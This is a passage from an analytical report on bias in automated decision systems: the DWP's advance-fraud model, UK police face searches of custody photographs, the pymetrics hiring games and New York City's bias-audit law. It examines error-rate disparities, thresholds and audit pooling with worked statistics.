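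The 7,000 refusals also make it possible to estimate how many honest people the model delayed. If 30% of referrals were correct, about 16,000 were wrong over the three years, and the department saved roughly £270 per wrong referral. If only 10% were correct, 63,000 were wrong, and it saved £70 for each. The department must know which estimate is closer, since it needed the precision of each group to calculate C. Without knowing the precision, outsiders cannot judge whether the check is proportionate, a question Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project raised when the savings became public.

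As a finding about discrimination, "minimal concerns" goes well beyond the evidence. The department had no results for eight of the nine protected characteristics, and for the ninth it had found a large disparity that it could not justify by the amount of fraud detected. It also did not say how large a disparity would make it stop using the model. "Minimal concerns" may be a reasonable description of the average harm, if most people really do wait only a day.

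### After the promise to retrain

The department promised in July 2025 to retrain the model and then measure the disparities again. In its transparency record, published that December, it repeats the "minimal concerns" conclusion and withholds 17 fields, including the amount of training data and how complete it is. It relies on a freedom of information exemption for material that could help criminals. Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would come in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year.

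The permanent secretary's letter about that assessment is dated 10 July 2026, and the Public Accounts Committee published it on 3 September (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026). It remains unclear whether retraining has reduced the disparities for older claimants and non-UK nationals. A better overall detection rate would not show that it has, because the model could improve on requests from younger people while still referring too many from older people. The test is whether new values of R and C, by age and nationality, are closer to each other and to 1. Preferably, the rate of wrong referrals would also have fallen.

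Another official body has cleared the model on nationality. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry in August 2026 with *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*. Confidential information from officials satisfied it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, and it concluded that the European citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage.

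That does not follow from the absence of nationality among the inputs. The hospital algorithm did not use race either, but it still disadvantaged Black patients through its use of their bills. In the fairness assessment, on which the IMA also relied, the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. The ratio may be lower for Europeans than for other foreigners, and the confidential data may show this, but the IMA's published summary does not give a separate figure for Europeans.

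Members of Parliament have had little more success in getting numbers. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. The answer is presumably accurate if a caseworker's review of an advance does not count as a fraud investigation, but it omits the one model for which the department has published ratios.

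The department's next use of AI could affect many more people. In November 2026 the department was testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, with staff still making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims under that programme by March 2025. In 2024-25, they found errors in 20% of the claims they reviewed, compared with 24% in a random sample the department checked for its fraud statistics. The comparison is unfair to the programme because the random sample includes errors as small as 10p, while reviewers look for larger ones. Testing whether a new model chooses claims better than chance will require a random sample judged by the same standard, with results for each group.

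## Face searches of the UK Police National Database

Forces across the UK use the Police National Database (PND) to share custody photographs, taken when people are detained at a police station. British police can search about 19 million of these photographs for a face that resembles a suspect's. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the search software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They ordered a stricter setting that greatly reduced the problem, then reversed the order a month later because forces were getting fewer leads. Unlike the Department for Work and Pensions, which had played down the disparities it measured, the police chiefs acknowledged theirs.

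### How a search works

An officer starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a source such as CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. The software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, scores custody photographs by their similarity to the probe and returns a list of the best matches, called candidates. Police can limit the length of the list and set a threshold, the minimum score a photograph needs to appear on it. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests it commissioned on the software.

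A search can fail by missing the person in the probe when their photograph is in the database, or by returning other people when it is not. The false positive identification rate measures the second kind of failure. It is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one candidate above the threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, gives the results of the Home Office's tests in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It found these rates at five thresholds.

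| Threshold | Right photograph found, per 1,000 searches for people in the database | False result, per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold produces more correct matches but also more false results, and each further reduction adds more false results for every correct match gained. Going from 0.90 to 0.85 adds 55 correct matches and two false results, while going from 0.80 to 0.70 adds eight correct matches and 299 false results.

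### Testing the software on 401 volunteers

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. Each volunteer had custody-style portraits and pictures taken with a smartphone and an ordinary camera, and nearly all took selfies. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody images from the Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own custody-style photograph was among these images, and in another 3,914 it was not. With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

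The next table shows how many of every 1,000 searches for people not in the database gave a false result.

| Person in the probe image | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 0.4 | 24 | 116 |
| Asian | 2 | 40 | 186 | 437 |
| Black | 6 | 55 | 237 | 510 |
| White women | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| Black women | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Black men | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |

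Most press reports quoted the results at 0.80, where the rates were 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Almost all the false results for Black people came from searches for women, and the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

The gap between white people and the other two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. But claims that the software is "100 times" more likely to be wrong about one group than another rest on very little data. The volunteers included 168 white people, who would have accounted for roughly 1,600 of the searches, so a rate of 0.04% amounts to about one false result, and one more would have halved the ratio.

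The ratio is also a poor guide to which threshold does less harm. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false results for Black people was well over 100 times the rate for white people. At 0.70 it was 4.4 times the white rate, but the gap between the two rates had grown from 55 to 394 per 1,000 searches. A police force that judged fairness by ratios alone, as the four-fifths rule does, would conclude that the lower threshold was fairer to Black people.

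Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false result in the test, but it made the rate of missed matches differ between ethnic groups. The software then found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. The laboratory considers this less serious than false results because a missed match has little effect on the person in the picture, although it may matter greatly to the victim of a crime.

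### Who appears in the false results

A false match harms someone whose photograph is in the database, because police may treat them as a suspect. Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, reported that the database includes images of large numbers of people who were arrested but never charged.

False candidates usually belong to the same ethnic group and sex as the person in the probe image, so the mix of people police search for also affects which groups the false candidates come from. The laboratory estimated which groups the top false candidates would come from at a threshold of 0.70 if the same six groups appeared in probe images in the same proportions as in national arrest figures.

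| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women have by far the highest error rate per search, but police search for so many more men that Asian men and Black men would appear more often among the false candidates. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias does.

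These estimates still assume equal numbers of photographs from each group, which the real database is unlikely to have. If its 19 million images followed the arrest figures, they would include about 13 million of white men, some 440 times as many as in the test, and about 190,000 of Black women, only six times as many. More photographs mean more chances of finding a lookalike, so at any given threshold the real system should produce more false results than the test did, and the gap between these two groups could be considerably smaller. The laboratory's test shows that the software is worse at telling some faces apart, but not how often a search of the whole database goes wrong for each group.

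The test images were also better than much of what police use. They were sharp, usually well posed, and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. A still from a distant security camera may have far fewer. The laboratory warned that scores vary with image quality, so police might have to adjust the threshold.

### The higher threshold lasted a month

The Home Office had some warning before the laboratory's work. Its own tests in 2022 found that an upgrade had increased correct matches sevenfold, but that false positives were more common for women than for men and performance varied between racial groups. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, to reconstruct what happened next.

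After hearing the laboratory's findings in September 2024, the council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results "of limited benefit", and the council withdrew the order the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effects of bias by race, age and sex.

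The forces had a serious argument, because a missed match can leave a rapist unidentified, while an operator may need only a few minutes to reject a false match. But the fall from 56% to 14% includes both correct and false matches, so it doesn't measure how many useful leads the forces lost.

In the laboratory, the software found 92% of the volunteers whose photographs were in the database, even at a threshold of 0.90. If police images were as good as the test images, and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, the 14 results per 100 searches would mean that at most about 15 of those 100 people were in the database. At least 41 of the original 56 results would then have contained only wrong people. The higher threshold would have removed these false results and lost the police about one correct match in every 100 searches.

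Correct matches also get low scores when images are blurred, so the higher threshold could have removed many of them. If 40 of the 100 people were in the database and the old setting found them all, the new one lost at least 26 correct matches, which would make the forces' objection much stronger. Police could have tested which account was closer to the truth by taking a random sample of the searches that no longer returned results and counting how many had led to the right person. The published figures don't include this count.

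There were also options besides the old and new thresholds. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 still found 97.4% of the people in the database, and the differences in false results between groups were not statistically significant. Newer software was another option. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes Cognitec as saying that later versions are more accurate and much less biased. Cognitec has an obvious interest in that claim, but police were indeed using an older version, 5.5, which is why the laboratory tested it. The current version was 5.9.

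The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use in December 2025. According to the Home Office's summary, the software at the police setting found the right photograph in over 99% of searches where there was one to find. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 was too strict to achieve that, so the police setting was probably about 0.80 or lower. The widely quoted rates of 4.0% and 5.5% may therefore be close to the rates at the police setting, or too low.

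### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs learned of the bias. It said that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". That phrase is hard to justify, because the laboratory measured the bias in searches for people who are not in the database. Such searches would be about 85% of the total if the test images were a good guide to police images, and police cannot know beforehand whether a search is of this kind. Even when the right person is in the database, the list can also include other people.

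Its second argument was that trained staff check every candidate and that no officer acts on a match alone. The laboratory did not test this safeguard. If staff wrongly accept one in 100 false results for every group, far fewer people will be wrongly suspected, but the ratio between the groups will stay the same.

The ICO, the government's data protection regulator, complained that it had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney made the complaint in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The regulator could not judge whether the risk was acceptable without knowing about it. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had started using the technology without adequate safeguards. It said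 there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, objected to the decision, telling Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights. His criticism would be fairest if most of the lost leads were false. If many were correct, the police chiefs had to weigh unsolved crimes as well as convenience. They would still have had to explain why people who were falsely matched should bear the harm.

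Campaigners have sometimes claimed more than the evidence supports. Wilding and Boffey suggest that thousands of suspects could have been misidentified in the more than half a million searches police ran between 2018 and 2024. Thousands of people may well have appeared in search results by mistake, but how many became suspects depends on the checks that followed. No one has published a count of people whom police questioned because of a false match.

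### Wrongful arrests

No published evidence establishes that a PND search caused a particular wrongful arrest. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no such arrests by November 2025, but a force may not notice that a search led to a wrongful arrest, or may not report it.

In *Facial Recognition Technology*, a letter to the home secretary dated 19 March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said the campaign group Liberty had told it of alleged wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities after face recognition errors. For one case, more recent than the laboratory's report, the letter refers to a February 2026 newspaper article about an Asian man arrested over a burglary 100 miles away. The letter does not say which database the police had searched.

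A better-known case involves live cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist instead of searching the PND. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, says police detained him for 30 minutes after the cameras wrongly identified him. The police did not arrest him.

The committee asked the Home Office how it tracks arrests that follow a mistaken identification, and how many there had been. It also asked whether police were still using the old algorithm and whether they would have to use the new one at a setting without significant bias. The last question matters because the 2024 reversal was a change of setting, and police could make the same change with better software.

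### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Idemia's algorithm uses a different scoring scale. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong match was 3,051, so any threshold between the two found every volunteer and produced no wrong matches.

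The new algorithm's false results were also spread more evenly between groups when the laboratory deliberately set the threshold too low. Overall, 2% of searches gave false results. The rate was 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for white people, and the differences were not statistically significant. Black women still had the highest rate of the six groups, at 3.8%.

This is a large improvement, but the Home Office overstated it in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) by describing the algorithm as "proven" to be without bias. The test used the same clear images and the same 180,000 custody photographs. A search of 19 million photographs will probably return some wrong faces with higher scores, and a poor probe image will give the right face a lower score. Either change would narrow the range of thresholds that separates correct matches from false ones, and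 together they could eliminate it.

The algorithm is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in operation during 2026. In February a minister, Lord Hanson, said that tests in real police work would begin in the coming months (Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, 2026). By November the Home Office was telling forces they could start using it in 2027.

Police will not necessarily have to keep to a safe threshold when one is introduced. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test refers to "recommended settings" and says that the police can consider changing them "as a matter of operational policy". The police chiefs relied on the same freedom in 2024.

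### Inspectors' findings and the planned law

The Home Office asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, to examine how forces use these searches, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises their findings. In some cases officers relied too heavily on possible matches and made too few other checks, which undermines the Home Office's main safeguard. Forces had also kept custody images that they should have deleted, and they did not always record their searches. Without a record, neither the force nor the person suspected can later trace a mistaken suspicion to the search that caused it.

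The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Most of the searches were probably of the PND, because the average of about 24,000 a month is close to the Home Office's figure for that database. If so, the setting that reduced the share of searches returning a possible match to 14% in 2024 cannot have been in general use.

The government plans to change the law. Its response to a public consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), promises specific powers and duties for the police and a new oversight body that can enforce standards. The Home Office says developers or police will have to have systems independently tested for bias by age, sex and race, and the new body could ask a court to stop a force from using a system if it breaks the rules.

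None of this yet limits the threshold a force can use. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) of 17 November, but asked how national technical and operational standards would emerge and who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament. A requirement to test for bias would not by itself have prevented the 2024 decision, because the police chiefs already had the test results when they made it.

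## The pymetrics hiring tests and New York City's bias-audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use software to screen job applicants to have an annual bias audit, which measures how often the software passes people of each sex and race. The auditor may combine results from many employers and many kinds of job. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) show that combining results can hide large disparities in individual positions. They studied pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants by how they played online games. Across all jobs combined, its software met the four-fifths rule for every racial group. But about a quarter of the applications from Black people went to positions where the software recommended Black applicants far less often than another group.

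### From games to a recommendation

Employers had their applicants play 12 or 16 games on the pymetrics platform, designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role, whom the employer picked, from a random set of profiles in the pymetrics database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those who played more like the employees than like the random profiles. The software recommended everyone who scored above 0.5.

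On average, that was 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Employers made the final choice, and some received finer grades than yes or no. But a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues think employers very likely rejected the people the software did not recommend.

The model was therefore trained to measure how closely applicants resembled current staff, as a proxy for how well they would do the job. The training data did not need to include anyone who had done the job badly. If nearly all of a bank's analysts studied mathematics and play the number games quickly, the model will reward quick play whether or not it makes anyone a better analyst. Fifty people is also a small sample, and if 6% of them are Black, the model has only three examples of good Black employees.

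Pymetrics knew its models could be biased and tried to correct each one before a client used it. In a 2021 study that the company paid for, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. In 2023 the company's own researchers compared selection rates across all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

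Neither result guarantees that a particular model treats applicants for a particular job evenly. A developer can test a new model only on people who have already played the games, and later applicants may differ from them. This may be why some models failed in use, but Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so the cause is unknown.

### One position at a time

The company gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, the company could remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings.

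Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications, as the vendor's researchers had done, and got the same reassuring result. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then tested each position separately. A position counted as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and its gap with the most selected group was statistically significant. The test of significance was

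z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

For Black applicants, the researchers had enough data to test 772 positions. Even if every position treated all groups alike, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would find about 39 significant gaps by chance, in one direction or the other. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests and is meant to keep false positives to about 5% of the findings. The correction reduced the number of positions showing adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, or 10.6% of those tested.

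| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correction | 75 | 136 | 46 | 17 |
| Adverse impact, after correction | 47 | 82 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

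The last row uses the corrected counts. The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.87% of all applications Black people made. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the 25.87% as a share of Black applicants, but the share of those applicants who applied to at least one of the 82 positions was 30.7%.

If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications would have gone forward. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, compared with about six in the pooled figures.

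Combining positions within each job category still hid most of the adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although eight of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, for both Black and Asian applicants. For all jobs, the study's tables give an aggregate ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, compared with 0.90 from the pooled rates. The 0.84 figure, which also passes the four-fifths rule, appears to be an average over positions, with each position's ratio calculated against the group selected at the highest rate for that position.

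### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens for two positions, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 (white) |
| Second position | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (Black) |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

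Selection rates are equal when the two positions are pooled, but each position fails the four-fifths rule on its own. Neither failure is likely to be due to chance, since z is 3.1 for the first position and 2.9 for the second. The first employer's preference for Black applicants does not help a Black applicant who wants the second job.

Pooling can hide a gap even when no position favours the disadvantaged group. Suppose the test for a warehouse job passes 80% of applicants from each group, while the test for a finance job passes 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. Of 200 Black applicants, 150 apply to the warehouse and 50 to the finance firm. Of 200 white applicants, 50 apply to the warehouse and 150 to the finance firm. The pooled selection rates are 67.5% for Black applicants and 57.5% for white applicants. An auditor would conclude from these rates that the software slightly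 favours Black applicants, even though the only difference in pass rates is at the finance firm, where they are at a disadvantage.

Pooled rates can also show a disparity that exists at neither employer. Suppose the warehouse passes 80% of each group and the finance firm 40% of each group, and this time most of the Black applicants want the finance job. With the same 150 to 50 split, the pooled rates are 50% for Black applicants and 70% for white applicants. The ratio is 0.71, so a vendor could fail a pooled audit only because of which jobs each group applied for.

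US guidelines call for assessing each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the results of a vendor that screens for 156 employers should also be examined job by job, and these examples support their argument.

### Gaps in the evidence

Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race. The researchers expect their counts to be too low because they missed affected people who did not report it and could not test positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. The missing answers could also make the ratios too high or too low if applicants who disclosed their race played the games differently from those who did not.

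Adverse impact is hard to detect in positions with few applicants. If a model recommends 12 of 30 Black applicants and 110 of 200 white applicants, the ratio is 0.73 but z is only 1.5, so the position does not count as showing adverse impact. Many of the 690 tested positions that showed no adverse impact on Black applicants may have had too few Black applicants for the test to detect it.

The method pushes the count up because it compares each group in a position with the one that does best, and with several groups, one will usually do well partly by luck. Luck matters more when the groups are smaller. After the researchers also divided applicants by sex, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on them. The rise from 26% may partly reflect the larger number of groups, but luck is a poor explanation for an average gap of 29 points.

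The study's biggest limitation is that the researchers could not test whether the games predict who will do a job well, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally good model with a smaller gap. Either point could decide a discrimination case. The results also come from one vendor, and other kinds of screening may behave differently.

### People whom every model turned down

Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days, so someone who applied to several employers did not get a fresh assessment from each. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company, so an applicant could get the same score from two employers. More often the models differed, but they still relied on the same game results.

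Of the people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% (about 3,600) were not recommended for any of them. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% (about 21) were not recommended for any. The paper's summary gives the 4% figure, which describes very few people. 84% of applicants applied only once, so they could not have gone without a recommendation across several applications.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these shares with a baseline in which the decisions are unrelated. For three firms, the baseline is how often three different people, one at each firm, would all be turned down, given each position's actual rejection rate. As a simplified example, if every position turned down 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, unrelated decisions would leave 3% of people with no recommendation after four applications and 0.02% after ten. The real share of people with no recommendation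 was higher than the researchers' baseline for every number of applications.

They then made the same comparison with data from Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that data, the share of applicants who heard back from no company was close to the baseline. The researchers treat the contrast as evidence that dependence on a single vendor causes repeated rejection.

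But Kline and colleagues wrote their résumés to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Weaker applicants are more likely to fail repeatedly, even if every employer judges them independently. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance of passing at any position and the other half have a 20% chance. Half of all applications pass, so the baseline for ten failures in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. But each weaker applicant has a 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, chance of failing all ten, so about 5.4% of all applicants fail every time. That is more than the 4% in the pymetrics data, even though the example assumes no shared vendor.

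The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, which affects their finding on repeated rejection but not the one on adverse impact. Still, when employers share a single vendor, someone who plays the games with a fever has that result used in every pymetrics application for the next eleven months, whereas separate tests would give them another chance each time. With their data, the researchers cannot separate this effect from real differences in ability.

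Applying more widely would have helped. The researchers took a random sample of applicants and had pymetrics score 939 of them with 495 models. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers also looked only at models for positions that shared applicants with the ones each person had chosen. Each person would then have needed to apply for 25 positions for fewer than 0.1% of applicants to get no recommendation, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been unrelated.

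### What New York's audits must measure

The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm says the notice informs people of a right to opt out, but the rule does not require employers to offer an alternative process.

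For a tool that passes or fails candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score and compares the share of each category that scored above it.

The median may be far from the score an applicant needs to get an interview. Suppose a tool scores 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and 50 from each group score above the median. The ratio in the audit is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are white and four are Black, the ratio of Black to white interview rates is 0.25.

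The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or show that the tool predicts performance at work. The law also does not require an employer to act on a bad result. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The example includes just 12 Asian women, so the ratio is unreliable, but an employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool, as long as it obeyed the ordinary laws against discrimination.

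The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies if a score counts for 40% of a decision and two interviews count for 30% each, but not if all three count equally, even though the tool and the applicants' results may be much the same. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law also excludes tools that search a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply.

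### An audit can borrow other employers' results

An employer that has contributed its own records, or has never used the tool, may rely on an audit that uses data from several employers. The rule sets no minimum contribution. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says in its guidance that the other employers need not have used the tool to hire for the same type of position.

A small employer's disparity can disappear in such a pool. Suppose a firm's tool passes 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, a ratio of 0.6. The firm sends its records to the vendor's auditor, who combines them with those of 5,000 applicants from each group at other companies, where the tool passes 55% of each group. The pooled ratio is 0.99, and the firm can meet the city's requirement by publishing it.

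Several pymetrics clients could have relied on one audit in the same way. If their pooled ratios resembled the whole dataset's, the employers responsible for the 82 positions could all have published a passing figure for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and note that the city's worked example seems to combine data from different positions and employers.

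Allowing pooled data makes sense because an employer that has hired eight people with a new tool cannot learn much from its own records, and a first-time user has none. But the city could have let small employers use pooled data while requiring separate results for every position with enough applicants, as the researchers did with a minimum of 30.

An auditor may use test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The department has set no standard for either significance or test data. It also bars auditors from guessing people's race or sex from names or other information. This avoids one source of error, but an employer that doesn't ask applicants for their race or sex may then get an audit based largely on people who never applied to it.

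### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8.

The missing documents do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that their tool carries too little weight in the decision to be covered. Outsiders cannot tell why an employer's documents are missing, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, said the law gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" over whether it applies to them, as NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports. The city had originally proposed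 to cover most such tools.

This discretion also makes the published ratios a poor guide to hiring software in general. An employer whose private test produced a ratio of 0.6 has an incentive to decide that its tool is only one factor among many. Employers that publish are more likely to have no embarrassing results, or to have a good pooled figure from their vendor.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

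The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers posted the results. The number of actual violations may be lower, but the review covered only companies that researchers and campaigners had already found to have published audits, so it left out employers that had published nothing.

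In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had little chance of seeing any. It relied mainly on complaints, most test complaints were misrouted, and applicants who never get a notice may not know they have anything to complain about. The department misjudged the risk by taking a lack of complaints as a sign of compliance.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, use the city's technical experts and check that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, citing limited resources. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

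### New resources and the same rule

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech before a City Council hearing in October, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The extra staff could check employers who publish nothing, which the department previously said it lacked the resources to do.

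More enforcement would not change what an audit measures. In July 2026 the city's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still listed the rule that took effect in July 2023, including its provisions on pooling. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including their hiring, but does not amend Local Law 144.

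### Mobley v. Workday

Job applicants are also suing a vendor to try to find out how screening software works. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, in 2023. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 Rita Lin, the federal judge hearing the case in California, provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

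A federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday in June 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The same day, Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, described a plaintiff who says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs. That matches Mobley's complaint, so the "California lawsuit" is probably his case. In September the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of a much larger class, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

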